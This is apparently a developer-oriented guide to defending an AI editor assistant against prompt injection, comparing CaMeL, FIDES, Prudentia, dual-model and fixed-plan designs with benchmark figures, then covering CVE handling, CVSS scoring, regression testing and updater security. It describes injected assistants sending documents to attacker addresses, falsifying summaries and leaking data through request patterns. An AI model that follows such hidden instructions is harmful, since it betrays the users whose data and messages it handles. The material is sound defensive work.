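*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, treats the origin of the input, access to resources and the infrastructure as separate design choices. Moving the model onto the device changes the infrastructure, but the assistant can still read a stranger's document and, if it has an email tool, send files to the wrong person.

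Whether the model runs locally or in the cloud, the damage an attacker can do depends mainly on the tools the assistant can use. If the assistant only returns text, and the editor loads nothing from the web to display it, using a cloud model makes data theft by attackers no easier than using a local one, although the cloud provider receives the document.

A local model may also be easier to fool than the cloud model it replaces. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection defences, ran a fixed set of attacks on five undefended models. The attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Because models differ this much, the developer has to test the one that will ship. A local model also runs without the cloud provider's injection classifiers, though the developer can add others, and it improves only when users install an update.

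If the team chooses a cloud assistant, the program needs its own rules for what the assistant may do, because signing in does not establish this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the user authorised. The program should enforce its rules even when the model has followed an attacker's instructions.

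### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to keep untrusted text away from decisions about tools. In the simplest, the action selector, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined tool calls and never sees the results. This works well for requests such as "Make the headings blue". Because the model never reads the document, hidden text in it has no effect, but the model also cannot summarise anything.

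#### A fixed plan

In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes its whole plan from the user's request before the program fetches any outside text. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking the plan against the security rules and then carrying it out unchanged. Because the plan is already fixed, instructions hidden in the fetched text cannot add a step. If the plan is to read a report and save a summary, no text in the report can make the program send an email.

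Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even when the sequence of tool calls is fixed, hidden text can still alter their inputs. If one step is "find the contact's address in the report", the attacker can supply the address.

#### A reader with no tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and calls the tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can use that name to have the program display or send the output without receiving its text.

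Google DeepMind researchers later found a weakness in this pattern. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so hidden text in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without having read the hidden text.

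#### Labels that follow the data

The missing piece is a record of where each value came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the program derives something from two sources, it joins their labels, an operation written ⊔:

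T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

When data from several sources is combined, the result is labeled untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read it. A model's answer is labeled as if it came from everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it.

The program then checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and any inputs that matter are trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is in the data's set of readers. The second rule alone would not stop an injection from triggering a message, but it would limit the message to information its recipients were already allowed to see.

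### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines all three ideas. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to look up Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting the next day:

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
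2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the last email and records that the text came from an outside source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", and they record where a value came from and who may read it.
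5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. It sends the reminder if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise asks for approval.

If hidden text replaced Bob's address with the attacker's, the fifth step would catch the change. The check is ordinary code that compares labels, so rewording the hidden text would not get past it.

The design can also keep private text from a cloud provider. The privileged model needs to be capable because it writes the program. Extracting an address is easier, so a small local model may be able to do it. The cloud provider would then see the request but none of the emails. The local model could still return a false answer.

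#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging, with hostile instructions in some of the data. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks. Two studies from 2026, *AgentSys*, which proposes a rival defence, and AutoDojo, tested CaMeL on other models. Their rates in the table are not directly comparable with each other because the tasks and attacks differ.

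| Study and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| AutoDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack and worked equally well against new attacks generated by AutoDojo. But with CaMeL, the assistants completed only 39% to 68% as many tasks as they did without it. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest figure, 68%, so better models may reduce the loss. It also gained the least security, because attacks seldom worked on it even without CaMeL.

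CaMeL cannot do some tasks, whichever model it uses. The privileged model has to write its program without seeing any results, so it cannot follow a request such as "do whatever today's to-do list says".

#### Where labels get lost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents on 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL reduced attack success to nearly zero. All the attacks that still worked relied on data losing its label when it passed between agents, much as documents lost the Mark of the Web when they came out of an ISO file. An extended version of CaMeL that passed the labels along with the data stopped every attack.

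In the same test, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so a zero is limited evidence of security. The paper attributes this result partly to the attacks in the benchmark and warns against treating it as general immunity.

A partial copy of CaMeL may achieve very little. *INFUSE* (2026) kept the ordinary assistant and added only a gate on commands, with rules based on the user's request. In tests of five models on 200 attack cases each, the gate barely changed attack success. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL. The gate probably made little difference because the model still read the hostile text directly, so the attacker could use any command the gate allowed.

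#### What CaMeL costs to run

Somebody has to write and update a policy for every tool, and strict policies produce more approval requests. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both limitations, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies. The second model also adds calls, which take time. Using response times for GPT-4, Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Their figures may be unreliable, since their reference list names a different paper in the entry for CaMeL, but the design does require the extra calls.

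Data can also leak through the assistant's behaviour. In one example, a program reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Anyone who can see the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests, even though no request contains it. A developer can limit the number of repetitions or forbid loops whose length depends on private data.

### FIDES and the number of approvals

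Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses the same kind of labels but lets the assistant adjust its plan as it works. It hides a result from the main model only if reading it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The main model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text, or read the text itself, after which the program will block many actions.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no answer. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The main model needs only a yes or no to decide whether to create the event. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the main model to act on it. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", and the date and guests also come from the email, so the policy should require approval for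 guests the user doesn't know.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on 97 AgentDojo tasks. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The policy therefore provided the guarantee, and hiding the text mainly helped the assistant finish more tasks under it:

| Type of task | Ordinary assistant, no policy | Ordinary assistant, policy on | FIDES, policy on |
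|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Travel was the exception because the policy allowed many travel tools to run after the assistant had read untrusted text. Hiding that text did not help FIDES, and GPT-4o often misused the hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

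The zero result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real team has no such list of attacks. In one banking task, the assistant changed the user's password because a payment looked suspiciously large. The policy allowed this because the benchmark's attacks never use payment amounts, but a real attacker who sends the user money can choose the amount.

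Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that completion rates make such designs look worse than they are. Researchers usually compare a protected assistant that may never ask for help with an unprotected one that can do anything. Real products ask the user before risky actions, so the fairer question is how much the assistant can finish without asking. With the model o3-mini, the answers were:

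| Design | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant that asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Same, but asks only when labels break a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and rules, so that it can look for a plan that breaks no rules. With o4-mini, when both systems could ask for approval, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%), but its successful tasks needed 19.2 approvals in total, compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

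Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to vouch for a whole piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the email, one careless approval turns the attacker's text into trusted data. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop harmful actions, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A program should offer this kind of approval only for short text that it can show in full, including any hidden parts.

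In a second test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires reading untrusted text, so the result is weak evidence of how Prudentia would perform on harder tasks. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust the tools and their descriptions, so they don't address the hostile tool descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested.

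### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much simpler test for teams that are not going to build a labelling system. Within one session, an assistant should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

A task that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for theft, but C also covers changes such as deleting a file.

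For an assistant that manages email, Meta gives three ways to comply. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without private data, which removes B. It could send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An assistant can also change its combination during a session. It might research a topic on the web and then read internal files, as long as the program turns off the assistant's ability to communicate first.

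The rule is too loose in several cases, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a version of the diagram that labels every pair "Safe". An editor's assistant with A and C could follow a hidden instruction to overwrite the user's notes, even without access to anything private. An assistant with B and C reads only trusted sources, but a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's file. The rule also covers only one session, so if the assistant saves notes, hostile text in them can return in the next session. Meta says that the rule targets the most serious consequences, and that following it is not enough to protect against excessive privileges or misinformation in a reply.

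In other cases the rule is too strict. It restricts actions based on what the assistant can do during the session, even when hostile text cannot influence a particular action. For example, a user may type an address and ask the assistant to send a private document there. If the model that chooses the address has read only what the user typed, hostile text cannot change the recipient. CaMeL can allow this even though the session has all three properties, while the rule would require supervision. People who see many such approval requests will start approving them without reading.

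The Rule of Two is therefore most useful early in planning, when a team can still remove a property. A design that needs all three properties should have labels or a fixed plan, because otherwise it has to rely on approvals.

### One task under each design

Suppose a user downloads a supplier's report and asks the editor's assistant to summarise it and email the summary to their manager. The report contains two hidden instructions for the assistant, one to send the summary to a different address and the other to describe late deliveries as on time.

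| Design | Can hidden text change the recipient? | Can it falsify the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant with an email tool, in the cloud or on the device | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed plan or two models, and the user names the manager | No | Yes |
| Fixed plan or two models, and the address comes from the report | Yes | Yes |
| CaMeL or FIDES with a rule that recipients must be trusted | No, unless the user approves the new address | Yes |
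| Rule of Two with a person checking the draft | Only if the person misses it | Yes, unless the person compares it with the report |
| Assistant returns text, and the user sends it | No | Yes |
| No assistant | No | No, because the user writes it |

With CaMeL, the privileged model writes a plan that takes the manager's address from the user's address book. The model has not read the report, so the hidden line cannot affect that choice. If the user had said "send it to the contact in the report", the address would carry an untrusted label and the program would pause for the user's approval. The approval request should show where the address came from, because the user can learn little from an unfamiliar address alone.

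The false summary gets through because the quarantined model has to read the whole report, including its hidden lines. The model's answer is untrusted, but the policy must allow untrusted text in the body of the email or nobody could send a summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an email that causes an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, which would block the false summary but also keep the assistant from completing the task.

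The confidentiality label matters if the user also asks for figures from a salary file. Anyone may read the supplier's report, but if only the user and the personnel department may read the salaries, only they may read a summary that includes both. The program would therefore refuse to email the summary to the manager, or ask the user first.

The summary can also spread the attack. Tallam and Miller give the example of a hidden instruction to forward a file, which the assistant repeats in its summary for a person to read. The manager may also have an assistant, and an ordinary email does not carry CaMeL's labels. The manager's assistant should treat the summary as untrusted text even though it comes from a colleague.

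For this task, an editor's developer can write the plan in ordinary code, behind a button called "Summarise and email", instead of using a custom interpreter. The program sends the report to a model with no tools, puts the reply into a draft as plain text, and lets the user pick the recipient. This stops an attacker from changing the recipient and takes little work, though the developer has to build every such task in advance. Labels are more useful in a coding assistant, where users ask for things nobody planned.

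To make a false summary easier to notice, the program can remove invisible text from the document before the model reads it. It can also show the relevant passage from the report beside each sentence of the summary, using ordinary code to copy the passage so that the model cannot alter it. A reader could then see "deliveries were punctual" next to a table of late dates. Showing passages this way does not help with omissions, because a missing penalty clause leaves no sentence to check, so anyone about to sign a contract should still read the original.

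## Finding, rating and shipping fixes

Testers will miss some flaws even in a careful design, so a developer needs a way to receive reports of flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto every user's computer. The public record of the Notepad link flaw, CVE-2026-20841, shows most of these stages, including a first fix that was incomplete.

### From a report to an installed fix

The person who finds a flaw usually reports it to the developer privately. The finder keeps it secret while the developer works on a fix, often for an agreed period such as 90 days, and both sides publish once the fix is out. The developer first repeats the attack on a clean machine and finds out which versions it affects. For a flaw in ordinary code, one successful attempt is usually enough to confirm it. A report of a prompt injection should also give the model, the settings and the number of attempts, because the attack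 may not work every time and a developer who tries it once without success may wrongly close the report.

Confirming a report also takes judgement. Anthropic, for example, declined one report of file theft and accepted an equivalent one filed a day later. A developer can make these decisions more consistent by writing down in advance what documents, web pages and the assistant must never be able to do, and accepting any report that shows one of those rules can be broken.

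Microsoft's *Windows Notepad App Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) and the press coverage give this sequence:

- 10 February 2026: Microsoft publishes the flaw. News reports give 11.2510 as the first fixed version.
- 12 February: Microsoft lowers the severity score.
- By 20 February: an example of a malicious file and a full technical analysis are public.
- 12 March: Microsoft revises the advisory "to comprehensively address" the flaw. The fixed version is now 11.2512.

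Microsoft does not explain what the earlier version missed. In February it described links that load and run remote files, and in March it described "both remote and local files", so the earlier version probably missed something involving local files. Help Net Security reported that the first fix made Notepad warn users about unusual links, but they could click through the warning. A tester checking such a fix should click through too and see what happens.

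Several people probably found the flaw independently. Help Net Security named three finders in February, and Microsoft listed 11 by March, though some of the later names may have reported gaps in the first fix. If that many well-meaning people can find a flaw, an attacker can too, which is a reason to act on reports quickly.

It is hard to tell how long Microsoft took. It reserved the CVE number on 3 December 2025, 69 days before publication, but companies can reserve numbers in batches before they have flaws to assign them to. Microsoft reserved the number for the Excel flaw, CVE-2026-26144, in the same second as one for a separate Copilot flaw.

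Vulnerability databases can list outdated version numbers for a fix. Microsoft lists every Notepad version before 11.2512.26.0 as affected. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the same range in one field, but in October 2026 the field that many scanners match against still ended the affected range at 11.2510. ManageEngine's *Notepad (Microsoft Store) vulnerabilities*, a page from a maker of patching tools, lists both versions as fixes. An administrator who relies on either source could mark a computer running 11.2510 as safe. The developer's advisory is more reliable, and testing the installed version with a harmless link is more reliable still.

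### How a fix reaches the user

| Route | Example | Who has to act | What can delay it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system update | Windows' monthly update | The system's maker, then whoever approves the update and restarts the computer | The monthly schedule, testing, postponed restarts | Update history and system build number |
| App store | Notepad | The developer, and the user only if automatic updates are off | A blocked store or a computer that is seldom online | The program's version number |
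| The program's own updater | Excel, Notepad++ | The developer, then the updater or the person who accepts its offer | Programs left open, slow update schedules | Version number and the signature on the program file |
| The provider's servers | EchoLeak, SearchLeak | The provider | The time needed to write the fix | The provider's statement, or a harmless repeat of the attack |

Underhill (2026), in *Windows Notepad RCE Flaw Exploits Markdown Files*, warns that Microsoft delivered the Notepad fix through the Microsoft Store, not the Windows cumulative update. A company could therefore install every Windows update and still have the flaw. The older Notepad.exe that comes with Windows was not affected, so an inventory has to distinguish between the two.

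A fix on the provider's servers reaches everyone almost at once, but the provider still has to write it, and Microsoft took five months to do that for EchoLeak. Users have no version number to check, but they can ask the provider when it made the change and which attack route it closed, and run their own harmless test.

Fixing a flaw in a cloud assistant may also require updates on the device. In March 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-26133, an "AI command injection" in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could disclose information. The record has 20 entries for programs on Android, iOS and Mac, each with its own fixed version. Someone who used Outlook, Teams and Word on one phone needed three updates.

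### What the severity scores measure

A CVSS base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it can do. Both disputed scores use version 3.1 of the scale, in which each field has a fixed numerical value. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of the impact and exploitability parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The exploitability part is

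8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

#### Notepad: from 8.8 to 7.8

Microsoft first scored the Notepad flaw 8.8 and said it let an attacker run code "over a network". A mirror of the NVD's change history shows that on 12 February the score changed to 7.8 and "over a network" became "locally". NVD published no score of its own, so in this case Microsoft was correcting itself.

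The attack vector accounts for the whole difference. A network attack has the value 0.85 and a local one 0.55:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

Adding the impact part, 5.873, gives 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8. Replacing 0.55 with 0.85 raises the exploitability part to 2.835 and the score to 8.8.

The flaw was just as dangerous after the change. A stranger could still email the file, and the victim still had to open it and click. Microsoft kept "remote" in the title because it describes where the attacker is. An administrator who had planned an urgent update on 11 February had no reason to postpone it on the 13th.

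#### Excel: 7.5 or 4.7

NVD still scores the Excel flaw lower than Microsoft does. Microsoft's advisory, as copied by GCVE, calls the attack "zero-click" and labels the flaw "Critical", the top level of Microsoft's own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS. GCVE also reproduces NVD's score.

| Field | Notepad, Microsoft | Excel, Microsoft | Excel, NVD | Question for setting priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
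| Attack vector | Local | Network | Network | Can the attack arrive over a network, or does it take place on the victim's machine? |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | Low | Does the attacker depend on unusual conditions? |
| Privileges required | None | None | None | Does the attacker need an account first? |
| User interaction | Required | None | Required | Must the victim do something? |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Can the harm spread to a component with separate permissions? |
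| Confidentiality | High | High | Low | How much private data can get out? |
| Integrity and availability | High | None | None | Can the attacker change data or stop the program working? |
| Base score | 7.8 | 7.5 | 4.7 | |

The dispute over "zero-click" explains only part of the gap. Starting from Microsoft's rating and adopting NVD's choices one at a time gives these scores:

| Rating | Score |
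|---|---|
| Microsoft's | 7.5 |
| With user interaction required | 6.5 |
| Also with low loss of confidentiality | 4.3 |
| Also with changed scope, which is NVD's rating | 4.7 |

Requiring user interaction lowers the score by one point, and the lower estimate of the data at risk lowers it by 2.2. NVD's choices are typical of an ordinary cross-site scripting flaw, and Copilot doesn't appear in the short description in the CVE record. NVD's analysts may therefore have scored the script without considering the assistant. Microsoft knows what Agent mode can read, so its "High" rating for confidentiality is more credible.

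Microsoft's rating of "None" for user interaction is harder to accept, because the advisory does not explain how a spreadsheet could do harm before anyone opens it. A "zero-click" attack may still begin when the victim opens a file, but CVSS counts that as interaction. Microsoft follows this rule in its Notepad advisory, which gives a victim downloading and opening a file as an example of a local attack that requires interaction. Under the same rule, an Excel attack that starts when the victim opens a file would score 5.5, even with high loss of confidentiality.

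Copies of the record can add to the confusion. STAR Labs lists NVD's base score of 4.7 beside a "temporal" score of 6.5. A temporal score adjusts the base score for the state of exploits and fixes, and can't be higher than it. The 6.5 belongs with Microsoft's base score of 7.5. Action1 gives the 7.5 but rates the flaw "Important", while Microsoft rates it "Critical".

#### Setting priority

The public records include two other measures besides CVSS. One is an assessment by the US agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation of either flaw. CISA judged that an attacker could automate the Excel attack but not the Notepad attack, and that the Notepad flaw gives total control of the affected component while the Excel flaw gives partial control. The other is EPSS, a forecast which FIRST publishes along with CVSS. It estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In late October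 2026, the estimate was 9.0% for the Notepad flaw and 1.3% for the Excel flaw.

Microsoft's severity labels rank the Excel flaw higher, but its CVSS scores and EPSS put the Notepad flaw first. Both fixes are available, so most people should install both. An organisation that has to delay one should choose based on how it uses the software. The Excel flaw is the greater risk for a finance department that runs Copilot's Agent mode on spreadsheets from outside, while a company that has turned Agent mode off is more at risk from the Notepad flaw.

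The fields about exploits in vulnerability records also go out of date. In August 2026, Microsoft's Notepad record still marked exploit code as "unproven", six months after Help Net Security showed an example malicious file.

### Why a fix for prompt injection may not last

A CVE record works well for flaws in code because it can list the last affected version and the first fixed one. A model's tendency to follow instructions in a document has no such cutoff between versions. A developer who marks a prompt injection as fixed usually means that the reported attack no longer succeeds.

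EchoLeak sent data out of Copilot through Teams, and after Microsoft fixed it, SearchLeak sent data out through Bing. In both attacks the model followed an attacker's text, and each fix could close its route without stopping the model from following such text. The record for CVE-2026-26133, which came between the two, does not describe Microsoft's fix, but its long list of programs suggests that at least part of the fix was in the apps.

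Closing a route is still worthwhile. A filter that blocks every outside image stops every attack that depends on one, however the attacker words the text. Retraining the model affects more routes but only lowers the success rate on each, and the next model may behave differently. For every reported injection, a developer should therefore record whether ordinary code now blocks the harmful action and how often the model still attempts it. If code does not block the action, the developer should keep the report open even if the original wording no longer works on the model.

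### Turning each report into a regression test

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. To test for a past attack on an assistant, the developer needs to save the hostile document, the user's request, the model and its settings, and the observable harm. The developer then replaces the attack's harmful goal with a harmless one, such as a request to a test server, and writes two tests.

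The code test replaces the model with a script that supplies the reply or tool call the fooled model produced, and the program must refuse it every time. This test uses few enough resources to run on every build. The model test uses the real model and counts how often it produces the harmful reply or call.

| Reported attack | Code test | Model test |
|---|---|---|
| Notepad links | Click a link of every scheme, in every form | None, because no model is involved |
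| EchoLeak | Display a reply with every form of outside link and image, and look for requests | Put the email among ordinary ones and count replies that contain the test address |
| SearchLeak | Send the same reply in small pieces, and try every allowed site that forwards requests | Open the crafted link and count replies that contain the test address |
| Semantic Kernel's city filter | Supply code where the city name belongs | Hide the instruction in a hotel review and count calls that contain code |

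The developer should add variants of the saved attacks, since an attacker will not resend one that failed. If the developer also trains the model on the saved attacks, the model will score better on them than on new ones, so the developer should keep some attacks out of the training data.

A model test needs enough runs to reveal an attack that rarely succeeds. For an attack that works 2% of the time, ten fresh conversations give an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and about 150 give a 95% chance. Running 150 conversations for each of 200 saved attacks takes 30,000 conversations. A team that can't run that many every night can run a few per attack daily and the full set before a release or a change of model.

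#### Changes the developer did not make

A cloud assistant can change while the program on the user's computer stays the same. The provider may replace the model that a general name refers to, edit its standing instructions, adjust a classifier or send some requests to another model, as Anthropic does when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1. Any of these changes can make a previously blocked attack work again.

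If the provider offers dated model versions, the developer should choose one and move to the next only after testing. The program should also log which model answered each request, if the provider reports it. Running a small set of saved attacks against the live service every day can catch unannounced changes. If the attacks' success rate jumps, or a new model name appears in the log, the developer runs the full set of attacks. Until the results arrive, the program can switch off the assistant's riskier tools. The developer has to build that switch beforehand, and it should work without a new release.

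### The updater as an attack path

Users rely on the updater for every fix, but an attacker who controls it needs no other flaw.

#### Notepad++ in 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor for Windows, unrelated to Microsoft's Notepad. Notepad++ (2025) announced on 9 December that attackers had occasionally redirected traffic from its updater, WinGUp, to malicious servers, causing users to download compromised programs. The updater did not adequately check that downloads were genuine. The project had not yet established how the attackers redirected the traffic.

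Notepad++ (2026) blamed state-sponsored hackers in a second statement on 2 February 2026. Security experts had found that the attackers compromised infrastructure, and the project has since left its shared hosting provider. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, cites a report that attributes the campaign to the Chinese group Lotus Blossom. According to that report, the attackers redirected only some targeted users while everyone else received normal updates, which may have made the attack harder to notice.

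WinGUp fetches a small XML file with the new installer's address, then downloads and runs the installer. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* reports that each step lacked a check. Before version 8.8.8, released on 18 November 2025, the XML file had no signature, so an attacker could substitute another address. Before version 8.8.9, released on 9 December, the updater did not verify the installer's signature and certificate.

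Either check could have stopped the attack, as long as the attackers did not have the signing keys. The updater did not verify the XML file's signature until version 8.9.2, in February 2026, so signing the file gave little protection before then. ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) describes the result as two layers, one for the installer and one for the XML file.

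Notepad++ versions before 8.8.9 use their old updater to fetch the version with the better checks, so anyone who still has one should instead download the installer from the project's site and check its signature by hand. A computer that already ran a malicious update needs a full investigation, because installing a clean Notepad++ will not remove whatever the attackers added.

#### Signatures and old versions

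To sign an update, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's contents. The program includes the matching public key to check the signature. Changing even one byte of the file makes the check fail. An encrypted connection doesn't replace signing, because it protects the download only after it leaves the server, and the Notepad++ attack began at the hosting provider.

The updater must also check whose signature it is. Criminals can obtain valid certificates in other names, so "signed by somebody" is not enough.

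A genuine signature does not show that a file is current. An attacker who controls the server could offer last year's version, correctly signed, and then exploit a flaw that the publisher has since fixed. To prevent this, the publisher puts the version number in the signed instructions, and the updater refuses anything older than what is installed. The attacker could also keep sending old instructions that list no update. An expiry date in the signed instructions limits how long that works, because the updater can warn the user once they expire. If the publisher has to withdraw a bad release, the safest way is to republish the older code under a higher version number.

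A reviewer can test all this on a spare computer by pointing the updater at a test server. The server offers a harmless unsigned installer, one signed by a different publisher, a genuine old version, and instructions that have expired or been altered. The updater should refuse every one and show the user the reason.

#### Stolen keys

If a thief takes the only signing key, the publisher has no safe way to announce a replacement through the updater, because the thief can sign announcements too. The publisher therefore needs a second kind of key from the start, a root key that is stored offline and used only to sign the list of valid everyday signing keys. After a theft, the publisher uses the root key to cancel the stolen key and approve a new one, and the updater accepts the change because it already trusts the root key.

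The publisher can require several people to approve changes to the keys, for example by having each change signed with any two of three root keys. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least two are stolen is about 0.03%. Thefts of keys stored in the same office are not independent, so the keys should be kept in different places. The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, combines separate roles, several signatures and expiry dates.

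The publisher must also find out what the thief signed, publish a list of the genuine files and warn users through another channel. Users also need to remove certificates that are no longer needed, because these can still help an attacker who gets their keys. Notepad++ once had users install its own root certificate, and advised them to remove it when the project switched to a certificate from the commercial issuer GlobalSign.

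### How fast attackers follow

Once a fix is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. The Notepad analysis appeared within ten days of the first fix and about three weeks before Microsoft announced the complete fix. Automatic updates may have protected many users by then, but anyone still on version 11.2510 was exposed to a documented attack.

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further by 2027. The NCSC expected the most significant development to come from using AI to help find and exploit flaws.

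Defenders are also finding more flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on the NCSC's annual review of 3 November 2026. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

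Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

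The two November findings are compatible, since attackers can use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses without exploiting newly patched ones more often. Neither includes a figure for desktop programs. A server on the internet is exposed all day, whereas an attack on an editor usually requires someone to open a file, and nobody has reported real attacks using the Notepad or Excel flaws. The services a connected editor relies on are exposed more like an internet server. The NCSC warns that AI tools can find a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface in minutes, and an update server or an assistant's login token could be such a target.

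On 1 December the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The evidence, summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. The result weakens the case for waiting weeks to install a fix, although an exercise can't show how often real attacks will succeed.

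The developer of an editor can realistically aim to ship a fix within hours only if the regression tests run automatically and someone can sign a release at a weekend. Server-side switches can turn off a vulnerable feature while the team writes the fix. But an untested update can break the program for everyone, so the developer can send it to a small share of users first and widen the release over a day.

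### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) has set legal deadlines for some of these steps. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, including products already on the market. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs for one of its functions. This would often include an editor's cloud assistant. The Act largely excludes free software that its makers do not commercialise.

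The manufacturer must report two kinds of event to the national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a shared platform.

| | Flaw that attackers are actively exploiting | Severe incident affecting the product's security |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
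| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

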